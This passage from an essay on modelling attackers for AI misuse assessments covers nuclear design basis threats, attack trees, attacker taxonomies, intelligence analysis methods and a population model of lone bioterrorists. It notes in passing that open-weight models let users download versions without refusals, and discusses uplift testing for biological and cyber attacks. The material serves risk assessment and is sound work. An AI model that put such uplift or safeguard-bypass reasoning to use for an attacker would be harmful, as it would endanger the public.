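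Adding another layer of encryption looks like an improvement, and a designer who relied on intuition might well have chosen this version, but it makes the secret readable again. The saboteur wraps Bob's intercepted reply in a new message to Alice, and her automatic confirmation removes a layer of encryption. Doing this twice exposes the secret.

Dolev and Yao call their definition of security conservative because it concerns "the worst-case possibility". They count a protocol as insecure even if an attack works only when a particular user happens to start a conversation. Paulson (2022) calls the intruder "almost omnipotent" in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*. Cryptographers assume perfect encryption because no protocol could be secure without it, and because they are looking for attacks that bypass it. Even with this assumption, they cannot prove that a protocol will finish, because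 an intruder who can delete messages can always stop a conversation.

Worst-case reasoning succeeds here for two reasons. The attacker has a short, fixed list of powers, so a mathematician can check every way of combining them. The defence, adding a name to a message, also takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if saboteurs are very rare. AI misuse meets neither condition. Nobody can list everything a terrorist might do with a model, and withholding a model is a far greater sacrifice than adding a name. The proof also applies only to the listed powers, so it does not cover a thief who copies the key from Bob's computer.

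### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

Guards and barriers are expensive, so security engineers plan physical protection against a limited attacker. A design basis threat is the attacking force a site must be able to withstand. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examines how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets this threat for power plants. The NRC specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, and keeps the details secret. It tests plants with mock attacks by a professional team, which normally has to stay within those limits.

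The specified force is smaller than the largest one possible. Nuclear plants don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC's predecessor created that exemption in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. Plants also don't have to repel an attack from the air.

The NRC revised the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its staff chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but rejected it, partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger cell before it struck. Worst-actor thought experiments usually leave out this tradeoff, in which extra people make an attacker stronger but also easier to notice.

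GAO found the process generally logical but criticised how the NRC decided some other features. The staff consulted the nuclear industry while they were still analysing intelligence. The industry objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said defending against one of those weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis. GAO thought the process made it look as though the NRC had based the threat on what plants could afford.

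The NRC's commissioners then removed two weapons that the staff had concluded terrorists could plausibly use. The Department of Energy, which protects comparable sites, used similar intelligence but included weapons that the NRC left out. The commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, and officials said detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. OpenAI's refusal to publish its criteria for a dangerous model leaves outsiders with the same difficulty.

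Cost is a legitimate consideration. The industry estimated that its security improvements after September 2001 cost more than $1.2 billion for 65 sites, or about $18 million each. But if officials decide what attackers can do and which attackers a plant must stop in a single step, nobody can tell whether they left out a weapon because terrorists lack it or because defending against it is expensive. GAO later reported that the NRC had changed its procedure so that its threat analysts finish an initial assessment before they deal with industry comments. A rule that the NRC proposed at about that time assumed attackers who might work in several teams, enter from several points and be willing to die (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

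Even when an attacker is well specified, the required defence can change. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had voted to let companies lead the mock attacks on their own plants from 2028. In June the NRC proposed looser security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and promises continued protection against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputes this in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), saying that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

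### Attack trees

A design basis threat describes the attacker, whereas an attack tree, a method Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, sets out the routes to the attacker's goal. The goal, such as taking a cake from a locked office cupboard, is at the top, and the branches below it are ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one of the branches that meet at an OR, but all of those that meet at an AND.

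| Route (any one is enough) | Steps (all are necessary) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Force the lock | Buy tools ($40) | $40 |
| Copy the key | Buy the keyholder lunch and borrow the key ($15); pay a shop to copy it ($5) | $20 |
| Bribe the cleaner | Pay the cleaner to open the cupboard ($50) | $50 |

Costs add up at an AND. At an OR, the attacker can choose the cheapest route, so the cake costs $20 to steal. If the office buys a special key that costs $60 to copy, the cost of that route rises to $75. The thief will then force the lock for $40, so the new key adds only $20 to the cost of the theft. The key stops a thief with $30 but not one with $45. A thief who refuses to damage property would need $50 for the cleaner.

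An assessor can use the same reasoning for an AI model that makes one step of an attack easier. In the original tree, a guide that cut the cost of forcing the lock from $40 to $25 would not help the thief, because copying the key would still be cheaper. Cutting it to $10 would halve the cost of the theft. A model's effect on one step can therefore differ greatly from its effect on the whole attack.

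Engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, for accidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace their large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. Engineers estimate the probability of each component failure and combine these probabilities. If two independent failures each have a 1% chance, the chance of an accident is 0.01% if it requires both failures and 1.99% if either is enough. This is harder for attacks because an attacker may switch to another branch when a defender strengthens one. Both kinds of tree can include only the routes somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance, and that this assumption fits AI systems poorly.

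### Records of past attacks

Cybersecurity specialists have several standard ways of describing what attackers do. Zhang compares them in the paper that also surveys company safety policies.

| Tool | What it records | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin | Seven stages of an intrusion | Finding a stage at which to stop the attacker |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' tactics in real incidents | Imitating known attackers and finding gaps in defences |
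| STIX 2.1 | An attacker's type, role and sophistication, in standard terms | Sharing intelligence between organisations |

The stages of the kill chain are reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. STIX comes closer to describing the attacker as a person or group. It lists twelve types of attacker, such as criminal and terrorist, and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". These labels are for filing and exchanging reports, and they don't specify how much time or money a tester should allow.

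A method enters a catalogue such as ATT&CK only after somebody has used it and an investigator has described it. This is a small drawback for ordinary hacking, where incidents are common and attackers reuse what works, but a serious one for biological terrorism, which has hardly any incidents to record. Jackson and colleagues add that these frameworks were made for human attackers whose characteristics change slowly. The frameworks leave out AI systems that attack on their own and don't show how a new AI capability would make a particular attack possible.

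The NRC's analysts recommended leaving infiltration by air out of the design basis threat because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. But a tactic may be missing from the record only because attackers can't yet manage it, as with biological weapons.

### RAND's five tiers

A developer that wants to protect a model from theft needs a description of thieves who may not have tried yet. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights sorts them into five tiers:

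1. Amateur attempts
2. Professional opportunistic efforts
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions

RAND specifies adversaries by their number, knowledge, equipment, money and time. As Zhang summarises it, tier 2 is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Tier 5 is roughly a thousand specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

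With these figures, a company can state which thieves it expects to stop, and outsiders can understand the claim. For example, when Google DeepMind compares likely weapon-makers with a cybercrime syndicate, it is referring to RAND's tier 3. But in RAND's scheme, people, money and time increase together, which suits theft by organisations better than biological misuse, where a single person might have years of training and almost no money.

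### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy has six separate attributes, each with four or five tiers, so an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use, host or modify AI models | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from AI's help | None | Intuitive mastery |
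| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | One to four people who do everything | Institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access the attacker already has | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money for whatever else the attacker needs | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Time spent on the objective, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

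The attributes security engineers use to specify an adversary describe what the attacker could do. They don't include motive, so an assessor has to judge separately whether anybody wants to do it.

Zhang bases the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. At 2026 prices, the attacks of 11 September cost about $900,000 and Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so few attackers have spent that much.

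The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang uses preparation times from 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses Mandiant's figures for how long intruders were inside a system before detection, a median of 14 days in 2025. These figures leave out a hacker's preparation before the break-in, so the same tier can mean different things in the two fields. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both sources as rough guides.

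### Two profiles and two tests

Zhang fills in the taxonomy for two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Runs a model independently (2 of 5) | Builds tools around models (3 of 5) |
| Prior domain knowledge | Some specific expertise in microbiology (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts of hacking and can follow instructions (2 of 5) |
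| Organisational capacity | One person (1 of 5) | Five people with an informal leader (2 of 5) |
| Operational infrastructure | Shared university laboratory (2 of 4) | Purpose-built attack infrastructure (3 of 4) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time horizon | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to one week (2 of 5) |

A company might call both of them "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already knows the subject, so a quiz on biological facts would measure help they don't need. Zhang would test whether the model helps with long planning tasks, using participants with PhDs instead of second-year undergraduates. Testers could also give the model hints on steps the researcher can already do, because a failure at one of those steps might otherwise hide useful help later on.

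The criminals have money and tools but know less about their targets. Zhang would run several linked sessions, reflecting how a group shares work, and measure whether the model speeds up the criminals' research and reduces the expertise they need.

The profiles also help testers decide how many attempts to allow. If a try costs $20, the researcher can afford fewer than 50. The criminals can afford at least 2,500, but they have only a week, so time limits them as well as money. If each try takes an hour, they would need to run about 15 at once to fit in 2,500.

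Zhang's example shows how easily an assessor can put an attacker in the wrong tier. The code is for someone who runs a model on their own, but the description that goes with it is of someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the lowest tier. The difference matters because someone limited to a company's chatbot has to get past its safeguards, while someone who can run an open-weight model can download a version without refusals. Because Zhang published both the code and the description, a reader can spot the mismatch and ask which attacker the test should represent.

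### NIST's threat profile and the value of a specification

NIST's recommended threat profile covers the whole path from a malicious task to the harm. Zhang's taxonomy covers only the actor's means, but in much more detail, so a developer could use its six attributes to complete the part of NIST's profile that describes the actor. Without such a scale, two companies could both follow NIST's advice and assume very different attackers.

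A shared scale is useful mainly because it lets people compare results. Zhang gives a cautionary example from finance, where six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters chose different attributes to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Two AI developers can similarly report different levels of uplift because one tested novices for an afternoon and the other tested specialists for a month. If both publish profiles, a reader can at least see that the tests measured different things.

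Zhang also wants developers to commit to a profile before they see results, as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. A company would then find it harder to claim afterwards that it had only been concerned about novices. Outside auditors would check that the company had addressed all six attributes and that its tests matched the profile.

Such an audit would not establish that the company had chosen a strong enough attacker. The nuclear industry had good financial reasons to argue for a weaker one, but a regulator made the final decision. AI companies mostly write their own attacker profiles, and specifying a stronger attacker can delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

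A detailed profile is not evidence that the attacker exists. The taxonomy allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, and an assessor can describe one that fits nobody as precisely as one that fits a thousand people.

The tiers may be wrong or go out of date. Zhang included the shortest time tiers because AI may speed up attacks. The criminal who launched a credential-theft operation in under six hours would already fall into the lowest of these, even though the attack was not weak. Zhang checked the taxonomy against 13 criteria from a published method for building classifications, such as whether it is concise and whether its categories overlap. None of the criteria requires independent assessors to place the same attacker in the same tiers. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same case histories, then check whether attackers in higher tiers had done more damage.

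## How intelligence analysts model adversaries

Zhang's six attributes describe an attacker's means but not its motives. Intelligence analysts have to judge both, and motives are usually harder to judge. Analysts can often observe capabilities, since a satellite can photograph missile silos and a state needs years to build a large force. They have to infer intentions from speeches, intercepted messages and past behaviour, and a leader may lie, change plans suddenly or not have decided yet. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual for analysts, warns that analysis is especially hard when an adversary conceals its intentions, its capabilities or both.

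A company that reviews how people use its AI model has a similar problem. It can read what a user asked for but has to infer why the user asked for it.

### Soviet weapons and Soviet aims

According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, virtually all US intelligence collection and analysis on the Soviet Union during the Cold War concerned its military capabilities, and analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than stated them.

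Singer's formula defines perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent, so analysts who infer worse intentions from a larger arsenal count the same fact twice. Suppose they discover that a rival has 50% more missiles. If they also raise their estimate of its intent by 50% because of the missiles, the perceived threat rises by 125% rather than 50%. New missiles may be some evidence of hostility, but a state that fears an attack builds them too.

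US forecasts of Soviet forces were wrong in both directions. In the late 1950s analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, but by 1961 it had deployed only a handful. In the 1960s they expected too few. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a comparison of forecasts from that decade with the numbers the Soviet Union later built. The top of the forecast range reached the true number in only nine of 51 comparisons.

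The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, also thought that official estimates had understated Soviet progress, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. The board wanted outsiders to write a competing estimate, but William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused in 1975. His successor, George Bush, let three panels go ahead in 1976. The Los Angeles Times (1993) attributes the change largely to politics, because President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party in an election year. One panel studied Soviet air defences and another studied missile accuracy. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and became known as Team B.

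Team B complained that official analysts concentrated on weapons they could count and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority, and interpreted Soviet weapons programmes accordingly. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Team B also thought the Soviet Union should already have had a new type of submarine detector. When it found no sign of one, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed it in secret.

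That last inference breaks a rule of probability. If finding a weapon would raise an analyst's estimate of the threat, searching for it and finding nothing has to lower the estimate, at least slightly. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that a skilled group is misusing its model, and that its monitoring would catch such a group half the time and never raises false alarms. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. An assessor who imagines an attacker too clever to leave traces could keep the figure at 20% only if the monitoring had no chance of catching the group, and could not use the lack of findings as a reason to raise it.

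Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian, thought it unsurprising that Team B reached ominous findings, because it had started from ominous assumptions (quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*). Paul Warnke, an arms control official at the time, thought outside experts might usefully assess weapons, but that it should have been obvious they could not independently analyze another government's aims (reproduced in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*).

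Team B's criticism of the official estimates was better than its own forecasts. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review in the agency's files, calls the charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic and says Team B lacked documentation. But it agrees that analysts put too little effort into understanding what motivated Soviet military policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is more sympathetic to Team B and finds some of the same faults in current US assessments. The official estimates weren't reliable either. A 1989 CIA review concluded that they had overestimated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986.

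### The estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Much of the case that Iraq had a biological weapons programme depended on an informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on it as a chemical engineer. He had made this up (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). Analysts had other reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had also found a nuclear programme more advanced than US analysts had believed, so in 2002 analysts had reason to avoid another underestimate.

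Intelligence analysts took Saddam Hussein's secrecy as a sign that he was hiding weapons. He also seems to have wanted Iran to believe he still had them, which required leaving some doubt. Analysts who had considered his fear of Iran might have given this explanation more weight, although it would not have proved that the weapons were gone.

### The failure of imagination

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission listed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management before the 2001 attacks, and considered the failure of imagination the most important. It recommended making imagination a routine part of government work, by which it meant something more disciplined than inventing plots. It criticised the CIA's counterterrorism centre for not analysing, from the enemy's point of view, how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, and for not working out which warning signs to look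 for.

Some later exercises relied more on invention. The US Department of Homeland Security brought in science fiction writers for a day to think of ways terrorists could attack the country, and in 2019 the French army announced a team of science fiction writers to imagine future threats. In *Science Fiction Writers Helping Imagine Future Threats*, Schneier (2019) repeats his earlier view that the American exercise was "embarrassing". He attributes the failure to stop the 2001 attacks to poor central coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some lucky breaks for the attackers, rather than to a lack of imagination.

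The record partly supports him. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that extremists might be training at American flight schools, and in August agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui. The FBI did not connect the two reports. But a scenario about hijacked aircraft might have helped officials see the connection, so a lack of imagination and a lack of coordination could both have contributed to the failure.

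In a 2009 column that Boing Boing excerpts, Schneier also gives a reason to expect bias from long sessions of this kind. People asked to list threats think of the important ones first. When pressed for more, they turn to movie-plot threats, which they remember best afterwards because they came last and are the most vivid. A simple precaution would be to record participants' probabilities before the session and ask them to justify any change. Schneier accepts that writers can help with brainstorming if people who know the science stay in charge.

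### Four ways to work on a scenario

After the attacks of 2001 and the error over Iraq's weapons, US agencies put more emphasis on structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for questioning a judgement. A 2004 law required agencies to use them. *A Tradecraft Primer* describes twelve. Several start from a scenario and change it in different ways. The scenario might be, for example, that criminals use an AI model to shut down a country's card payments for a week.

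In What If analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has happened, such as criminals disrupting a payment system, and works out how it came about. The criminals must have broken into the system, stayed there unnoticed and had a reason to disrupt it. For each step, the analyst asks what somebody could have noticed months earlier. The answers form a list of warning signs, which is useful even if the attack is very unlikely. However, a reader may forget that the attack was only assumed and come to think it probable. Tetlock found, with experts on Canada and Japan, that working through detailed scenarios can raise probability estimates.

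High-impact/low-probability analysis begins in the present, with an event that most analysts consider unlikely. The analyst explains why the event would matter so much, sets out several ways it could happen and looks for developments that would make it more likely. In the payments case, one such development might be a single company coming to process most transactions. The technique leaves "low" undefined, so readers may take it to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Insurers do attach frequencies to such scenarios.

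Red Hat analysis can change which adversary counts as the worst actor. The analyst reasons from the adversary's aims and limits instead of asking what would do the most damage. A gang that lives on ransom payments has little reason to wreck the system that delivers them, and might prefer to threaten a shutdown. A state at war with the country might prefer to wreck the system. Attacker tiers record each adversary's capabilities, and Red Hat analysis adds what each would choose to do with them. The biosecurity professionals whom Olvera interviewed reasoned similarly when they asked why a killer would pick a virus over a bomb.

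An analyst may know little about how the adversary thinks. An analyst who imagines being a gang leader may learn only what an analyst would do with a gang. Team B found this fault in the official estimates, and assuming a uniformly hostile opponent doesn't correct it. Interviews with former criminals, court records and captured documents would give analysts better evidence to work from.

In devil's advocacy, someone argues the strongest case against whatever the group believes, so the technique favours neither alarm nor reassurance. The advocate looks for reasons the payment attack would fail if assessors are convinced it is coming, or for a way it could succeed if they have dismissed it. Experiments give the technique some support, but colleagues can ignore an advocate who is obviously playing a part, and one who sincerely holds the opposite view may be as biased as the group.

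### A matrix of competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, more than most of the other techniques. The CIA officer Richards Heuer developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

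Suppose an AI company notices a user who has asked for code that exploits a known software flaw. It considers three explanations.

| Evidence | Criminal | Hired security tester | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for code that exploits a known flaw | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Asks about one named company's network | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| That company says it has hired no tester | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
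| Registered under a false name | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Pieces of evidence against | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The request that caught the company's attention fits all three explanations, so it can't help the company choose between them. Without its row, the totals would still be 0, 2 and 2. An assessor who starts by picturing a criminal can easily miss this, because the request fits that picture so well.

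"Consistent" is a loose term, though. If 90% of criminals and 30% of students would make such a request, it is consistent with both, but receiving it should triple the odds that the sender is a criminal rather than a student. Evidence is useless for choosing between explanations only if it is equally likely under all of them.

ACH ranks the criminal first without accounting for how common criminals are. The table below shows what can happen when the company does account for it, using invented figures for 10,000 users who make the same request.

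| | Criminals | Testers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who make the request | 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Share who also fit the other three pieces of evidence | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Users who fit all the evidence | 40 | 9 | 180 |

Of the 229 users who fit all the evidence, 79% are students and 17% are criminals. The evidence has raised the chance that the user is a criminal from 1% to 17%, which may well justify refusing the request or looking more closely at the account. But the user is still most likely a student, and ACH gives the wrong answer.

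### Tests of the technique

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Agencies in the United States and Britain adopted it with little experimental evidence. When other specialists suggested testing it in 2010, Heuer asked whether common sense wasn't enough to show that considering several hypotheses improves analysis. The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that structured techniques in general had received little systematic evaluation.

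Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months of experience on average. Trainers taught ACH to 25 randomly chosen analysts in a half-day session, and taught the others only after the experiment. The analysts used 12 facts about a captured man, such as his language and age, to judge which of four invented tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

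| Analysts who | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (16 analysts whose working allowed a check) |

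ACH made analysts more thorough in several ways, but they were hardly more likely to find the right answer. This is probably in part because so few of them used the population shares, which aren't part of the method. The shares mattered because the largest tribe had 45% of the population and the Conda had 30%.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Just five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested the method as analysts apply it after brief training. Because the task supplied all four hypotheses, it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues doubt that the method would do better on real cases, where the evidence is vague and sometimes deceptive, but the experiment did not test this.

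The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The gap between the groups could be due to chance. Both totals exceed 100%, as support theory predicts when people judge several named possibilities one at a time.

Other experiments have mostly found no benefit from ACH. In 2004, the US research organisation MITRE tested confirmation bias in 24 people. ACH reduced it only among those without professional experience, partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with. The intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith used a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons and, according to Karvetski and Mandel, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received information. In an experiment with 191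 law students, those who used ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias sought similar evidence and gave similar ratings of a suspect's guilt.

Karvetski and Mandel used less tidy evidence in their own experiment. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, based on background checks worded in terms such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH were no more consistent than those who used no technique. They also tended to treat an even chance that one explanation was true as support for that explanation, merely because it was mentioned in the evidence. An assessor at an AI company could similarly treat a report that a user "may be a criminal" as support for that conclusion.

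Another experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, found that people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. In a case of AI misuse, a false name and a fake address on the same registration form may be a single sign of concealment, which an analyst who enters them in separate rows would count twice.

Some evidence supports analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Artner and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy on one of two problems. But the evidence is clearly too weak to support the claim that ACH makes analysts more accurate. What If, high-impact/low-probability and Red Hat analysis have been tested much less, and the case for them is mainly that they are sensible ways to ask a question.

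### Bias in both directions, and noise

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a broader criticism of structured techniques, arguing that the techniques treat each bias as something to reduce, when the opposite bias is also possible. Repeated warnings about overconfidence may make analysts underconfident, which studies of real intelligence forecasts have found they already tend to be. The history of Soviet and Iraqi estimates shows how a correction made after an underestimate can lead to an overestimate.

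Their other complaint is about noise, the random variation between analysts who see the same evidence, or in one analyst's judgements at different times. A technique with many loosely defined steps gives analysts more chances to differ. In ACH, one analyst may take "consistent" to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, while another takes it to mean that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. In the graffiti experiment, ACH did not make judgements more reliable, and only one of Dhami and colleagues' 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently.

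Defenders reply that accuracy isn't the only purpose. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values the techniques mainly because they make reasoning more transparent and leave a record that others can review. This is a good reason to write down hypotheses and evidence, and a company that has to justify a decision about an AI model needs such a record too. But in Dhami and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning.

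*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, objects that Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson list mental pitfalls to watch for without adequately explaining what justifies a conclusion. Probability theory supplies part of that explanation by specifying how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, which ACH does not do.

### Training and forecasting tournaments

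Teaching people to reason with probabilities has better support. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two explanations and then chose one. Only 53% chose the more probable explanation in all eight problems. After brief training with diagrams that count cases, as the table of 10,000 users does, the share rose to 83%. The training made analysts more consistent, which is easier than making their judgments about the world accurate.

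Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy more directly. Participants give probabilities for events such as elections or border clashes, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module in four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen. It improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained group.

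*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analyses two years of the same programme, in which 743 people made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People who updated their forecasts often, worked in teams and were open-minded tended to do better. Organisers assigned people to training and teams, so the findings about these are better evidence of cause than the link with updating, which may partly reflect how keen people were.

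An agency can also improve judgements after analysts have made them. In the experiment with the four tribes, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%.

These remedies work best on questions that have clear answers within a year or two. *Limits of Prediction*, another article in the CIA's journal, says that people forecasting further ahead do little better on average than chance or simple statistical models, though analysts do well when present trends continue. Forecasters get almost no feedback on rare catastrophes, because several years without one are compatible with very different yearly risks.

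### Uses on AI threats

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism is a What If analysis under another name. It makes falsifiable predictions, so it is easier to check than most scenarios, but most of those predictions would remain untested if years passed without an attack.

*SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a synthesis on a personal website, adapts these techniques to address errors in an AI system's own reasoning rather than to model attackers. It compares the biases a model acquires in training to those an analyst acquires from experience. The analogy may suggest useful checks, but it provides no evidence on whether the techniques improve forecasts of misuse.

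*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) proposed combining forecasts with scenario planning and red team analysis, in which analysts take the adversary's side. The paper is for intelligence agencies and does not focus on AI, but an AI developer could combine the same methods. After a Red Hat exercise on the payments scenario, for example, assessors could estimate the chance that a criminal group will demand a ransom from a national payment processor by the end of 2027, and the chance that investigators will find AI carried out most of the attack. Either event would be far more common than a week-long shutdown, so the assessors could find out within a year or so whether they had understood the gang.

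## Estimating risk over a whole population of attackers

A good forecast about one gang shows that assessors understand that gang, but a developer that releases a model must account for everyone else who might misuse it. The sum over attackers does this by estimating how many people there are and what shares of them could and would attack, instead of imagining one person. Researchers have now made such estimates for epidemics and computer worms.

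### Righetti's model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He counts a group of up to five people as a lone attacker if no state or terrorist organisation directs them, and he defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread between people, so he thinks his results are best read as a lower bound on total biological risk.

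The model divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups by education. For each group, Righetti estimates how many people could make a known virus in a working laboratory, how many of those would also get past practical obstacles such as detection by the police, and how many would spend at least a month trying in a given year. The table multiplies his central estimates for a world without further help from AI.

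| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People able to carry out an attack | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Share who try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
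| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but his detailed figures show that it is the share who get through.

The three groups together produce about 0.0087 attacks a year, or one every 115 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.17%. His own simulations give a median of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about 70% of the expected attacks.

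The share of people able to make a virus also depends on how long they keep trying, and a worst-actor scenario usually assumes persistence. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in one month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. In a survey he draws on, the median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the successful graduates would therefore be those who kept going for at least a year. An AI system could raise the total most by helping people succeed within three to six months, while more of them are still trying.

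### The same model with a more capable AI

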